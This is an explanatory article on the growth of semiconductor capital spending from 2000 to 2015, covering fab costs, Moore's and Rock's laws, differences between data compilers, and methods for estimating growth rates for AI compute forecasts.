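# Historical growth of semiconductor capital investment and its use in forecasts of computing capacity

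## What chipmakers invest in and why forecasters study it

Semiconductor capital investment is the money chipmakers spend on factories and the machines inside them. Chipmakers record it as capital expenditure (capex), which is yearly spending on long-lived assets. Nearly all the world's computation runs on chips from these factories, so the pace of investment affects how much computing capacity can exist a few years later. Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) have used growth rates of chip spending to estimate how much computation the world could perform at a given date and how fast that amount could grow. Many of those rates come from the 2000s and early 2010s, when investment grew unevenly.

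Forecasters study chip factories partly because there are so few of them. The essay *Slowing Moore's Law* counts fewer than 14 companies behind most of the world's production. It argues that the cost of their plants could become a major limit on computing progress, and that most AI forecasts had ignored this possibility. The large manufacturers also publish their investment budgets, which gives outsiders figures to use.

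### Fabs, wafers and the wait for output

A fab is a factory that makes chips on silicon wafers, which are thin discs, 300 millimetres across in most modern plants. Machines build circuits on each wafer layer by layer. A lithography system prints a pattern, other tools etch material away or deposit more, and the cycle repeats many times. The manufacturer then cuts the wafer into small rectangles, called dice, each holding one circuit. Some dice do not work. In *Moore's Law at 40* (2006), Intel co-founder Gordon Moore defines yield as the percentage of acceptable devices out of all those that a wafer could have produced. A fab's output therefore depends on its wafer capacity, which is the number of wafers it can process in a month, and on how many good chips it gets from each wafer.

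Most of the money chipmakers invest goes into machines. A typical fab holds 1,200 multimillion-dollar tools and costs about $10 billion, according to Intel's *How a Semiconductor Factory Works*. Quartz (2026) cites an estimate that machines make up 70% to 80% of the total cost. Samsung's plant in Taylor, Texas, involved $11 billion for equipment and $6 billion for construction. ASML's newest lithography systems cost about $380 million each.

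Some companies, such as Intel, both design and make chips. Others, such as Nvidia, only design them and pay a foundry to make them. A foundry is a company that makes chips to other firms' designs, and the largest is Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). A firm like Nvidia can sell very large numbers of chips while owning no fabs, so anyone collecting investment figures will find the capex behind its products in the foundry's accounts.

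New fabs take years to start production. VerWey (2021), in *No Permits, No Fabs*, found that about 635 fabs built on new sites between 1990 and 2020 took an average of 682 days from the start of construction to the start of production. That average excludes the permits and planning beforehand and the slow climb to full output afterwards. In TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), the chief executive, C.C. Wei, said construction takes two to three years and the climb another one to two. Construction time also varies greatly by location. The engineering company Exyte, cited in Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much*, put it at about 19 months in Taiwan and 38 in the United States. Two to five years is a fair range for the time from a decision to build to full output.

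In its January earnings call, TSMC (2026) said it planned to spend $52 billion to $56 billion during the year. Wei told analysts that this money would add almost nothing to output in 2026 and only a little in 2027, and that he expected the new supply in 2028 and 2029. In the meantime, the company was getting more wafers out of its existing fabs by raising productivity and converting equipment from an older manufacturing process to a newer one. Chip output can therefore grow for a while without new fabs, and comparing one year's capex with the same year's chip production does not show how much output the spending adds.

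### Four sums that are easy to confuse

Reports on the chip industry quote several large dollar figures, sometimes under similar names.

| Sum | Who pays | What the money buys |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmakers' capital expenditure | Foundries and other owners of fabs | Fab buildings and production equipment |
| Research and development | Chip designers, foundries, equipment makers | New chip designs and manufacturing processes |
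| Chip revenue | Buyers of chips | Finished chips or, from a foundry, processed wafers |
| Data-centre spending | Cloud and AI companies | Servers and the chips in them, buildings, power and cooling equipment |

Capital intensity is capital expenditure (capex) divided by revenue in the same year. In the first quarter of 2026, TSMC took in $35.9 billion and spent $11.1 billion on capex, a ratio of 31%. Conversable Economist, an economics blog, cites an estimate that TSMC's capex is typically 30% to 50% of revenue, and that capex plus research and development often exceeds 40% to 60%. If it is unclear whether a chipmaker's reported "investment" includes research, the figure can therefore be off by ten percentage points of revenue.

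The same dollar can also appear in the revenue of several companies. When a cloud company buys an AI chip, the payment is revenue for the chip's designer. The designer pays part of it to a foundry for the wafer, and that part is also revenue for the foundry. The foundry spends perhaps a third of what it receives on capex, and much of that becomes revenue for equipment makers. Adding these figures together counts the wafer more than once.

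Data-centre spending currently causes the most confusion, because cloud companies also record it as capital expenditure. Headlines about "AI capex" usually refer to this spending. It pays for the use of chips, among other things, while chipmakers' capex pays for the capacity to make more of them. A surge in data-centre spending can raise chip prices and fill existing fabs well before it leads to new ones.

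Capex also differs from revenue in timing. Companies earn this year's revenue from fabs they paid for some years ago, but they spend this year's capex to meet demand they expect some years ahead. Wei admitted in January to being "very nervous" about investing on that expectation, and said that doing so carelessly would be a disaster for TSMC. Capex plans and revenue forecasts can also change separately within months. In July 2026, TSMC raised its capex plan for the year to $60–64 billion and its forecast of revenue growth to more than 40% (Chen, *TSMC's US$100 billion bet*, 2026). In October it raised the revenue growth forecast again, to 44%, but left the capex plan unchanged (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged*, 2026).

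Capex and revenue track each other more closely over longer periods. Capex equals revenue multiplied by capital intensity, so if intensity is steady, they grow at the same rate and a forecaster can use either one. If intensity drifts upward, capex grows faster than revenue, and the forecast depends on which series the forecaster uses.

### Moore's law and Rock's law

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at a regular interval. Transistors are the tiny electrical switches used to build logic and memory. In 1965 Moore took a few data points from 1959 onward, saw a doubling every year, and extended the line for another decade. In 1975 he changed the forecast to a doubling every two years. Mollick (2006) notes that popular writing often describes the law as a doubling of performance every 18 months. Over ten years, doubling every year gives growth by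 a factor of about 1,000, compared with about 100 for doubling every 18 months and 32 for doubling every two years.

Moore described his law as "really about economics". He estimated that the industry had sold silicon for about a billion dollars an acre for as long as he had worked in it. If the price of a given area of silicon hardly changes while the number of transistors on it keeps doubling, each transistor keeps getting cheaper. This is the main reason a dollar has bought more computation with each generation of chips.

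According to Rock's law, the cost of a fab doubles about every four years. The law is named after Arthur Rock, an early investor in Intel. As with Moore's law, the wording varies. Ross (2003), in *5 Commandments*, applies it to the cost of semiconductor tools rather than whole plants.

The figures behind the rule are rough. Moore (1995), in *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law*, recalled that a piece of production equipment cost about $12,000 when Intel set up its first plant in 1968, and he expected the price to reach $12 million within a couple of years. That is a thousandfold rise in just under thirty years, or a doubling about every three. Quartz reports that a whole fab cost $4 million in the early 1970s and $14 billion by 2015, a doubling time of a little under four years.

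Rock's law fits four decades from end to end, but it has missed by a factor of three to five over much shorter periods. *Slowing Moore's Law* reproduces a passage in which Ross wrote that, by Rock's law, a fab should have cost $10 billion in 2003. The actual figure was about $2 billion, the same as in the late 1990s. Doubling every four years from $14 billion in 2015 would put a single fab at around $94 billion in 2026. TSMC's $165 billion commitment in Arizona comes to less than $28 billion per fab, because it covers six fabs, two packaging plants and a research centre, although Quartz presents the total as a match for Rock's law.

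Computation gets cheaper under Moore's law, but fabs get more expensive under Rock's law, so a company needs more money to enter the industry and a given budget buys fewer fabs.

### From spending growth to capacity growth

A simpler version of the calculation behind the forecasts appears in Moore's 2006 essay. Moore divided the chip industry's annual revenue by the number of transistors it shipped to get the average price of a transistor, which by then was about a ten-millionth of a dollar. Dividing revenue by the average price instead gives the number of transistors shipped.

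Forecasters put computation in the place of transistors. Computing capacity is the number of calculations per second that a stock of chips could perform, often in FLOP/s (floating-point operations per second). Price-performance is the amount of computation that one dollar of hardware buys. For the chips that buyers acquire in a given year:

capacity added = spending on chips × price-performance

Growth rates of quantities that multiply together approximately add, which gives the identity on which the forecasts rest:

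growth in capacity ≈ growth in real spending on chips + growth in price-performance

The sum is exact for continuous growth rates (yearly changes in the natural logarithm) and approximate for ordinary percentages. "Real" means that general inflation has been removed from the spending figures, and price-performance must then use the same constant dollars. Some statistical series instead correct chip spending with a quality-adjusted price index, which treats a better chip at the same price as a fall in price. Spending corrected this way already includes the improvement in the chips, so adding price-performance growth would count that improvement twice.

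To illustrate the identity, suppose buyers spend $100 billion on chips in one year and each dollar buys 10 billion FLOP/s, so they add 10²¹ FLOP/s of capacity. If real spending rises by 10% and price-performance by 30% the next year, they add 1.1 × 1.3 = 1.43 times as much capacity, a rise of 43%, slightly more than the 40% from adding the two rates. The equivalent continuous growth rates, 9.5% and 26.2%, do add up to the total rate of 35.8%, apart from rounding.

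Spending growth is the smaller of the two rates in this example, but it compounds. If both rates hold for ten years, yearly additions grow about 36-fold. If spending grows 5% a year instead of 10%, they grow about 22-fold, and at 20% they grow about 85-fold. An error in the spending rate that looks tolerable in any one year can change the ten-year result nearly fourfold.

Forecasting computing capacity from this identity requires several assumptions. The identity describes one year's purchases, while the world's computing capacity also includes chips from earlier years. If purchases grow steadily and chips last a fixed time, the total stock grows at the same rate as purchases, but after a sudden jump in spending it takes time to catch up. The identity also uses spending on chips, not chipmakers' capex. A forecaster who substitutes capex growth assumes that capital intensity stays about the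 same, and has to allow for the years between paying for a fab and selling its output.

AI capacity also depends on the share of chips that goes to AI. If that share rises from 10% to 15% in the year of the example, when total capacity grows by 43%, AI capacity grows by a factor of 1.43 × 1.5, or about 2.1. Such shifts are under way. TSMC expected its AI revenue to grow at a compound annual rate in the mid-to-high 50s of percent from 2024 to 2029, and Wei projected 25% for the company as a whole. If both rates held for five years, AI's share of TSMC's revenue would roughly triple. Revenue share is only a rough guide to the share of computation, since AI chips differ from phone chips in price and performance. While AI's share is rising, AI capacity can grow much faster than records of total chip spending would suggest, but the share cannot rise beyond 100%.

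In his 1995 paper, Moore tried extending the spending trend. He put the semiconductor industry at about 0.1% of gross world product in 1986 and calculated that, on the same growth path, it would reach 1% by about 2005, 10% by about 2025, and 100% by the middle of the century. He concluded that growth had to slow, and doubted that the industry could get much past 1%. His argument shows that a historical rate must eventually fail, but not when, and it does not rule out faster growth first. Forecasters who took their rates from the years 2000 to 2015 faced the same difficulty in judging how much growth over that period could reveal about later computing capacity.

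## Capital spending and revenue from 2000 to 2015

Chipmakers' capital spending was about $62 billion in 2000 and $64 billion in 2015. In between, it twice fell to less than half its previous peak and twice recovered. Chip revenue also fell in some years, but by 2013 it was about 50% higher than in 2000. Forecasters can therefore find rapid growth, steep decline or almost no change in this period, depending on which years they choose and whether they use capital spending or revenue.

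The capital spending figures below come from Gartner, a market research firm that counts what chipmakers worldwide spend on equipment and buildings. Revenue figures up to 2004 come from the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), the trade group of American chipmakers. Later revenue figures come from Gartner, except for one year from IC Insights, another research firm. All amounts are nominal.

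| Year | Chip revenue ($ billion) | Compiler of revenue | Capex ($ billion, Gartner) | Capital intensity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 204 | SIA | 62.4 | 31% |
| 2001 | 139.0 | SIA | 44.4 | 32% |
| 2002 | 140.8 | SIA | 27.8 | 20% |
| 2003 | 166.4 | SIA | 29.7 | 18% |
| 2004 | 213 | SIA | 48.7 | 23% |
| 2005 | 235.3 | Gartner | 47.2 | 20% |
| 2006 | – | – | 56.3 | – |
| 2007 | 255 | IC Insights | 63.4 | 25% |
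| 2008 | 255 | Gartner | 44.0 | 17% |
| 2009 | 226 | Gartner | 25.9 | 11% |
| 2010 | – | – | 56.5 | – |
| 2011 | 308 | Gartner | 65.8 | 21% |
| 2012 | 299.9 | Gartner | 58.7 | 20% |
| 2013 | 315 | Gartner | 57.8 | 18% |
| 2014 | – | – | 65.3 | – |
| 2015 | – | – | 64.1 | – |

Capex for 2000 and revenue for 2007, 2009 and 2011 are calculated from the compilers' other figures. The switch from Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) to Gartner data adds about 3% to revenue. For 2004, Gartner (2005) reported $219.9 billion and SIA reported $213 billion. For 2013, Gartner's *Worldwide Semiconductor Revenue Grew 5 Percent in 2013* (2014) reported $315 billion and SIA's *Semiconductor Industry Posts Record Sales in 2013* (2014) reported $305.6 billion.

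For the four years without a revenue total, the industry's value added (its output minus the cost of bought-in materials and services) indicates the direction of change. According to the US National Science Board's *Value added of semiconductor industry, by region, country, or economy* (2018), value added rose 9% in 2006, 32% in 2010 and 5% in 2014, then fell 3% in 2015. This series uses a broader definition of the industry, so its dollar amounts cannot replace the missing revenue totals.

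### The boom of 2000, the collapse and the recovery of 2004

Chip revenue grew 37% in 2000, according to *Semiconductor Market Tops $200 Billion for First Time* (2001). Gartner estimated that capital spending grew 84%, as reported in Vision Systems Design's *Gartner Dataquest forecasts 2001 semiconductor-market decline* (2001). During the boom, IC Insights had expected capital spending to rise 52%, to $50 billion. Its president, Bill McClean, was already warning that spending in 2001 would determine how long and severe the next downturn would be (Lunday, 2000).

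Revenue fell 32% in 2001, to the $139.0 billion recorded in the Semiconductor Industry Association's *2025 Factbook* (2025). Preliminary Gartner figures in Vision Systems Design's *Gartner Dataquest says 2002 marks the beginning of the road to recovery* (2002) show capex falling 28.9% to $44.4 billion, which implies $62.4 billion for 2000. Taiwanese companies cut their spending by more than half and Japanese companies by about 18%. Because capex and revenue fell by similar proportions, capital intensity stayed above 30%. A high ratio in such a year reflects collapsing sales and is weak evidence of enthusiasm for building fabs.

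Revenue stabilised in 2002, but capex fell by another 37%, to $27.8 billion. Chipmakers had too much capacity and bought equipment mainly to adopt new technology, such as copper wiring, according to Vision Systems Design's *Semiconductor equipment spending returns to positive growth in 2003* (2002). Strategic Marketing Associates, a research firm specialising in fabs, reported almost the same two-year fall, from $61 billion to $28 billion, in Vision Systems Design's *Strategic Marketing Associates forecasts semiconductor capital spending to rise worldwide* (2003). Because the two firms' figures are so close, the collapse is unlikely to be a result of Gartner's methods.

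Capex recovered more slowly than revenue. In 2003, revenue grew 18% (Shepard, 2004, *SIA Reports Global Semiconductor Sales Up in 2003*), while capex grew only 7.5% (Gartner, 2004, *Spending in 2004 on Track for 61 Percent Growth*). In 2004, revenue rose another 28% to a record high (InternetNews, 2005, *Chips Hit Record Sales in 2004*), and capex jumped 64%. Gartner (2005) attributed the surge in equipment sales to earlier underinvestment and judged that production capacity again exceeded demand by mid-2005. Capex in 2004 was still 22% below its 2000 level, although revenue had passed its 2000 peak.

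Before the recovery was complete, Jerry Sanders, the chairman of the chipmaker AMD, called 2000 a bubble that had distorted the industry's compound annual growth rate, according to Vision Systems Design's *SIA projects double-digit growth for global semiconductor sales* (2002).

### A memory glut, a financial crisis and a new peak

Revenue grew 7% in 2005, according to Gartner (2006), while capex fell about 3%. Capex then rose 19% in 2006, according to the first full count, published in RF Globalnet's *Semiconductor Capital Equipment Spending To Increase 4 Percent In 2007* (2007). Memory chip makers were competing to expand. Evertiq (2007) reported that one of them, Powerchip of Taiwan, raised its capex from $600 million in 2004 to $2.6 billion in 2006, or 92.3% of its sales. Gartner's Dean Freeman said the race was continuing "contrary to common sense, despite rampant overcapacity".

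World capex reached $63.4 billion in 2007, just above the 2000 peak. Instrument Business Outlook's *Semiconductors* (2008) put that year's research and development at $45.7 billion, or 17.9% of revenue, which implies revenue of about $255 billion. Capex fell 31% in 2008. In RF Globalnet's *Worldwide Semiconductor Capital Equipment Spending To Decline 26 Percent In 2008* (2008), Freeman blamed excess investment in the two previous years as well as the weakening economy.

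In 2009, capex fell another 41% to $25.9 billion, the lowest of the period, according to PCD&F's *Gartner Forecasts 113% Rise in Semi Gear Spending* (2010). Memory makers cut their spending by 54%, while spending on logic and mixed-signal chips fell 26%, according to Semiconductor Digest (2010). Revenue fell much less, dropping $29 billion, or about 11%, from the $255 billion that Gartner (2009) estimated for 2008. The investment cuts helped some sellers because the resulting shortages pushed up memory prices during 2009, as Gartner noted in its review of the year.

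Semiconductor capital spending more than doubled in 2010, to $56.5 billion (Gartner, 2011). Samsung tripled its spending that year and TSMC doubled its spending. Intel doubled its spending in 2011 (Design & Reuse, *Intel, Samsung 2012 Capex Budgets in a League of Their Own*, 2012). The world total reached a record $65.8 billion in 2011 (Comms Business, *Worldwide semiconductor manufacturing equipment spending to decline 11.6% in 2012*, 2012).

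The cutback that followed was mild. Capex fell about 12% from peak to trough, compared with 55% after 2000 and 59% after 2007. According to Gartner (2013), capex fell 11.9% in 2012, while revenue fell 2.6%. Capex fell another 1.5% in 2013 and then grew 12.9% in 2014, according to Gartner (2015). It fell 0.8% in 2015, a year in which chipmakers faced excess inventory and weak demand for PCs, tablets and phones, according to Gartner (2016).

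### The rebound that failed to arrive in 2015

Jewell (2023), in *Semiconductor CapEx down in 2023*, found that whenever chip revenue growth peaked at 20% or more since 1984, capex growth peaked in the same year. Capex almost always fell within the next two years. Fabs built with boom-year spending add capacity just as demand weakens, which lowers prices and makes the fall in revenue worse. Jewell thought steady investment based on long-term needs would be more logical, but hard to justify to stockholders, who support large budgets in boom years and resist them in weak ones.

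IC Insights' *Semiconductor Capital Spending Rebound Fails to Materialize in 2015* (2016) listed six periods since 1983 in which capex had fallen at double-digit rates: 1985–86, 1992, 1997–98, 2001–02, 2008–09 and 2012–13. After each of the first five, capex rose by at least 45% within two years. The larger increase typically came in the second year, because most chipmakers waited for four to six quarters of good results before raising their budgets much.

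Gartner's figures show the same pattern for the two cutbacks between 2000 and 2010. Growth was 7.5% in the first year after the 2001–02 collapse and 64% in the second. After 2009, the 118% surge came in the first year. IC Insights' *Semiconductor Industry Capex Forecast to Slump in 2019 and 2020* (2019) restated the pattern with the surge coming "two years later" in every case, which does not fit 2010. The original wording, "within two years", is accurate.

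If that pattern had held, the 2012–13 cutback would have led to a surge by 2015. Instead, IC Insights found that capital spending fell 1% that year, which it took as a sign that the industry was maturing. It still held that view in 2019, despite a 41% jump in spending in 2017.

Maturity may be part of the explanation, but the size of the preceding fall also matters. After a 55% fall, spending has to rise by 122% to regain its old level, so a large percentage increase is easier to achieve. The 2012–13 cutback was much smaller, and a 45% rise from the 2013 level would have taken capex to about $84 billion, far above any earlier year. In January 2015, IC Insights forecast a rise of only 6%, to $69.0 billion, according to Design & Reuse's *2015 semiconductor capex* (2015). Five rebounds are also a small sample from which to draw a rule.

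### Capital intensity fell for twelve years

The yearly ratios in the table are too erratic to show a trend. They range from 32% in 2001, after revenue had collapsed, to 11% in 2009, after chipmakers had stopped nearly all the spending they could. Jewell used five-year averages to smooth out such swings. Since 1980, capex has averaged 23% of chip revenue, with single years between 12% and 34%. The five-year average peaked at 28% in 1985, fell for nine years, and then rose to another peak of 29% in 2000. It fell for the next twelve years, to 18% in 2012, before rising again.

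Capital spending fell relative to revenue for most of the period from 2000 to 2015. Between 2000 and 2013, revenue grew about 50% by SIA's count, while Gartner's capex total fell 7%. Capex growth over these years therefore understates the growth of the chip market.

IC Insights' own estimates agree fairly well with the table, which puts capex at 17% of sales for 2008. That year, the firm expected about 17.5%, down from 20–22% in the previous four years and a range of 20–30% since 1995, according to Circuits Assembly's *IC Insights Downgrades 2008 Semi Forecast by $6B* (2008).

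Iltgen and Jewell disagree about when the decline started. In *Growing up*, an article from about 2005, Iltgen, a bank analyst, put capex at about 22% of sales until the mid-1990s and said it had been falling since. Jewell's average was still rising in the second half of the 1990s, and the ratios above 30% in 2000 and 2001 fit Jewell's dating better. Some of Iltgen's contemporaries expected the ratio to return to above 20%, but he expected it to keep falling, as the five-year average did until 2012.

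### Different companies, different trends

The world total combines companies that were expanding quickly with others that were giving up on new fabs. In 2005, the five largest spenders accounted for 40% of capex. Their expected share for 2012 was 64%, according to IC Insights' *Five Companies to Account for 64% of $61.4B Semiconductor Capex in 2012* (2012). Samsung and Intel alone made up 40% of the 2012 total. That year, the ten largest spenders reduced capex by 5% and all the others by 27%, according to IC Insights' *Intel and Samsung Forecast to Represent 42% of Semiconductor Capital Spending* (2013).

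Spending differed even more between individual firms. According to SemiWiki, a website about the chip industry, capex rose 94% at Intel, 61% at TSMC and 22% at Samsung between 2010 and 2014. STMicroelectronics and Renesas each cut theirs by 60% and Texas Instruments by 68%, as they relied more on foundries. Companies other than Intel, the foundries and the memory makers spent $21 billion in 2010 and an estimated $10 billion in 2015. The leaders' growth figures also depend on the starting year. Nearly all of Intel's increase came in 2011, when its capex rose from $5.2 billion to $10.8 billion, and it then stayed close to that level.

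Samsung had the most sustained expansion. From 2001 to 2012, its capex grew by an average of 19% a year, its chip sales by 16% and its research spending by 5%, according to IC Insights' *Semiconductor R&D Spending Rises 7% Despite Weak Market* (2013). These appear to be compound rates, because compounding the research and sales rates over eleven years would reduce research spending from 25% of chip sales in 2001 to about 8% in 2012, which is the share IC Insights gave for that year.

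If so, Samsung's capex grew nearly sevenfold while the world total grew by about a third. Its capital intensity also rose by roughly a third, while the industry's fell from 32% to 20%. According to IC Insights, Samsung prioritized production capacity over research because it mainly sold memory, which is a commodity. The starting year also raises Samsung's growth rate, since 2001 was a very poor year for chip sales. Samsung's 19% growth rate fairly describes one successful memory maker but would be badly misleading for the industry as a whole.

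IC Insights put capex at the four largest pure-play foundries (those that make chips only for other companies) at 23%, 30% and 24% of what it called "final sales" in 2010, 2011 and 2012, according to Design & Reuse's *Pure-Play Foundries Spending Big on Capital Equipment* (2013). These shares are easy to misread as annual growth rates, a reading that would imply foundry capex had doubled in three years.

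"Final sales" most likely means the value of foundry-made chips when the companies that designed them sell them. The four foundries were due to spend $16.6 billion in 2013, which was 53% of their combined sales but only 24% of final sales, so final sales were about 2.2 times the foundries' own revenue. If so, the 24% is comparable with the 18% IC Insights reported for the whole industry, because world chip revenue also values a chip at the designer's selling price.

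On this measure, the foundries did increase their investment sharply. Capex was 14–15% of final sales from 2005 to 2007, fell to 9% in 2008 and 12% in 2009, and then jumped to 23%. The share stayed high afterwards, but spending in dollars grew only modestly. The four companies' expected spending for 2011 to 2013 was $46.3 billion, so the $16.6 billion planned for 2013 was only about 12% above the average of the previous two years.

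### Why published totals differ

Four organisations produce most of the figures in circulation, and they count different things.

| Compiler | What it counts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Gartner | Equipment and facilities, all chip manufacturers worldwide | Capex of $64.1 billion in 2015 |
| IC Insights | Capex of chip manufacturers worldwide | $65.0 billion in 2014 |
| SIA | Chip sales worldwide, but capex of US companies only | US capex of $23.7 billion in 2011 |
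| SEMI | Sales of chipmaking equipment worldwide | $36.5 billion in 2015 |

Gartner's definition includes foundries and the companies that assemble and test finished chips. IC Insights relied partly on a survey of companies' plans, which in 2005 covered 46 major manufacturers, according to Silicon Semiconductor (2005). It also counted assembly and test companies. IC Insights is now part of TechInsights, whose current series covers foundries and companies that both design and make chips (TechInsights, *Semiconductor CAPEX Forecast*, 2026). That series begins in 2010, when capex had just doubled, so it leaves out both of the great collapses.

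SIA publishes worldwide sales from World Semiconductor Trade Statistics, an industry data organisation. SIA's capex figures come from the filings of US companies and are much smaller than the world total, at about 36% of Gartner's figure in 2011. They also give a lower capital intensity, averaging 10–15% over two decades. US chip designers without fabs probably account for much of the gap.

SEMI, the trade association of equipment suppliers, leaves out buildings and other facilities, so its total for capital spending in 2015 was little more than half of Gartner's. Equipment spending also swings more widely than total capital spending. In 2010, by Gartner's count, equipment spending rose 143% and total capital spending rose 118%.

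Gartner also used the label "capital equipment spending" inconsistently. In October 2008, its text put "capital equipment spending" for the year at $47.1 billion, but its table listed that figure as total capex and put equipment at $33.5 billion. Gartner (2009) again used the equipment label for the 2008 total of $44.0 billion. A year later, the same label meant equipment alone, at $16.6 billion for 2009. Comparing those last two figures gives a fall of 62% in 2009, but capex actually fell by 41%.

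Revenue totals also vary by source. For 2012, SIA counted $291.6 billion, Gartner $299.9 billion and IC Insights $317.6 billion, so the highest total was 9% above the lowest. A single source may also change its definitions over time. In 2009, Gartner removed solar revenue because its fast growth was distorting the picture of the chip industry, according to eWeek's *Gartner, IDC Agree, Semiconductor Sales to Decline 22 Percent in 2009* (2009).

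Sources that count the same spending usually agree on past capex to within a few percent. For 2010, IC Insights had $54 billion and Gartner $56.5 billion. The gap is larger for 2003. The research firm iSuppli put that year's spending at $33.8 billion (Circuits Assembly, *iSuppli*, 2008), 14% more than Gartner did. Revisions to past years are similar in size to these gaps. Gartner first put 2006 spending at $56.3 billion, but the growth rate it published a year later implies about $60 billion.

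Gartner printed forecasts in the same tables as past results, but the forecasts are far less reliable. In July 2005, it expected capex of $62.7 billion in 2008, and actual spending was $44.0 billion. In October 2007, it forecast $59.8 billion for 2009, more than twice what chipmakers spent that year. During the recovery, its forecasts were too low. In June 2010, with almost half the year gone, it expected $47.5 billion for 2010, and actual spending was 19% higher.

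## Estimating a growth rate from a boom-and-bust series

Chipmakers spent almost the same amount on capital investment in 2015 as in 2000, after two collapses and two recoveries. To estimate a single growth rate from this series, a forecaster has to decide how much to weight each year. That choice can change the estimated annual rate by several percentage points.

### Three estimators

The simplest estimator is the compound annual growth rate, the constant yearly increase that would carry a series from its first value to its last. If spending is A in the first year and B in the last, n years later, then

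g = (B ÷ A)^(1/n) − 1

The years in between have no effect on the result.

A regression uses every year. It fits a straight line to the natural logarithm of spending plotted against time, and the slope of the line is the growth rate:

b = Σ(t − t̄) ln Xₜ ÷ Σ(t − t̄)²

Here Xₜ is spending in year t, and t̄ is the average of the years in the sample. A year's weight increases with its distance from t̄, so years near either end still count for more than those in the middle. The slope b is a continuous growth rate, and the equivalent compound annual rate is eᵇ − 1.

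The third estimator compares the average of the first k years with the average of the last k years:

g = (mean of last k years ÷ mean of first k years)^(1/d) − 1

where d is the number of years between the midpoints of the two windows. A window about as long as a typical cycle should contain both good and bad years, so k is four in the table below.

| Estimator | Revenue, from 2000 | Revenue, from 2001 | Capex, from 2000 | Capex, from 2001 |
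|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compound rate between end years | 3.6% | 7.0% | 0.2% | 2.7% |
| Regression slope, as a compound rate | 5.5% | 6.5% | 3.0% | 4.3% |
| Growth of four-year averages | 6.1% | 6.5% | 3.4% | 4.6% |

The capex data are Gartner's series up to 2015. The revenue series ends in 2014, at the $335.8 billion given in the Semiconductor Industry Association's *How Did the Global Semiconductor Market Reach Record Sales in 2014?* (2015). It uses the association's totals where available and other compilers' totals for 2005 to 2011, omitting 2006 and 2010, which have no total. All the growth rates are nominal, so they include inflation.

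For revenue, dropping the year 2000 raises the compound rate by more than three percentage points, but the regression rate by only about one point and the rate from averages by half a point. For capex, too, the compound rate changes most and the rate from averages least. The regression rate and the rate from averages are still biased, because the slump of 2001–03 falls near the start of the record and no comparable slump falls near the end.

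Comparing similar points in the cycle avoids some of this bias. Capex grew 0.2% a year from the 2000 peak to the 2007 peak and fell 1.0% a year from the 2002 trough to the 2009 trough. By this comparison, capex had no upward trend before 2010, and the 3% from the regression depends on the high spending of 2011 to 2015. That spending could have been a lasting new level or the top of another cycle, and a forecaster in 2015 could not have known which.

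The estimated growth rate also depends on which series is used. Gartner's figure for semiconductor capital spending was almost the same in 2007 and 2015, but sales of chipmaking equipment fell from $42.8 billion (EDACafe, *Another negative year for SC CapEx*) to $36.5 billion (SEMI, 2016) over the same years, a decline of 2.0% a year.

### One starting year can double the rate

Chip revenue was $204 billion in 2000, $139 billion in 2001 and about $336 billion in 2014. The compound annual growth rate to 2014 is (336 ÷ 204)^(1/14) − 1, or 3.6%, measured from 2000, and (336 ÷ 139)^(1/13) − 1, or 7.0%, measured from 2001. Over another ten years, revenue would grow 43% at the lower rate and 97% at the higher one.

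A starting year 30% below trend adds about 0.36 to the total logarithmic growth, or about 2.5 percentage points a year over 14 years. A longer period reduces the error, but slowly. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *2024 Factbook* (2024) measures growth from the 2001 trough to $526.9 billion in 2023 and reports 6.0% a year, although its figures give 6.2%. Starting from 2000 would give 4.2%, so moving the starting year by one year still changes the estimate by two points over more than two decades.

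Capex swings more than revenue, so its estimated growth rate depends more on the choice of start and end years. Capex grew 10.0% a year from 2002 to 2011 but shrank 9.3% a year from 2000 to 2009, even though both periods last nine years and overlap for seven.

### Compound, continuous and average rates

Forecasts often mix two kinds of growth rate. If g is the compound rate and r the continuous rate, then g = eʳ − 1 and r = ln(1 + g). The difference is small for slow growth (7.0% compound is 6.8% continuous) but large for growth as fast as chip technology's.

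*Accounting for Growth in the Information Age* (Jorgenson, 2004) reports that the number of transistors on Intel's processors rose from 2,300 in 1971 to 42 million in 2000, or "34 percent per year". This is a continuous rate, equivalent to 40% compounded annually. Compounding 34% over the 29 years would give about 11 million transistors, little more than a quarter of the actual number. The paper also gives a doubling every 18 to 24 months as 35–45% a year, which is again a continuous rate, equivalent to 41–59% compounded annually.

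Compound and continuous rates can appear in the same paper. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) describes a doubling every two years as about 40% a year, which is a compound rate, but lists the fall in transistor costs as 0.50 a year, which is a continuous rate. A continuous decline of 0.50, or 50%, a year cuts the cost by 39% in a year. Continuous rates of decline can exceed 100% a year, which is impossible for compound rates.

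Averaging the yearly percentage changes gives a third figure, which overstates growth more as the swings get larger. The fifteen yearly changes in Gartner's capex series from 2001 to 2015 average +6.3%, although spending grew only 0.2% a year. For example, a 50% fall followed by a 100% rise leaves spending where it began, but the two changes average +25%.

### How far an extrapolation can miss

Even a well-chosen rate needs an error range. Farmer and Lafond derived one for technology costs by comparing two descriptions of a noisy exponential trend. In one, costs scatter around a fixed line, and a bad year has no effect on later years. In the other, a random walk with drift, every shock permanently moves the starting point for the next year:

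yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

Here y is the logarithm of the cost, μ is the average yearly change in y (the drift), and n is a random shock with standard deviation s. The same equation can describe spending.

A forecaster who has observed m yearly changes estimates the drift by averaging them. The forecast for T years ahead is the latest value plus T times the estimated drift, and it can miss for two reasons:

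- The shocks of the next T years add up. Each has variance s², so together they contribute s²T.
- The estimated drift is itself uncertain. An average of m independent changes has variance s²/m. The forecast multiplies the drift by T, which multiplies its variance by T², so this error contributes s²T²/m.

Past and future shocks are independent in this model, so the two contributions add:

variance of the log error = s²(T + T²/m)

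With s = 0.3, m = 15 and T = 10, the variance is 0.09 × (10 + 6.67) = 1.5. The standard deviation is 1.22, which corresponds to a factor of e^1.22, or about 3.4, in either direction. A forecast of $100 billion therefore has a one-standard-deviation range of $29 billion to $340 billion, and roughly a third of outcomes should fall outside it. Uncertainty about the drift accounts for 40% of the variance at ten years and half of it at fifteen.

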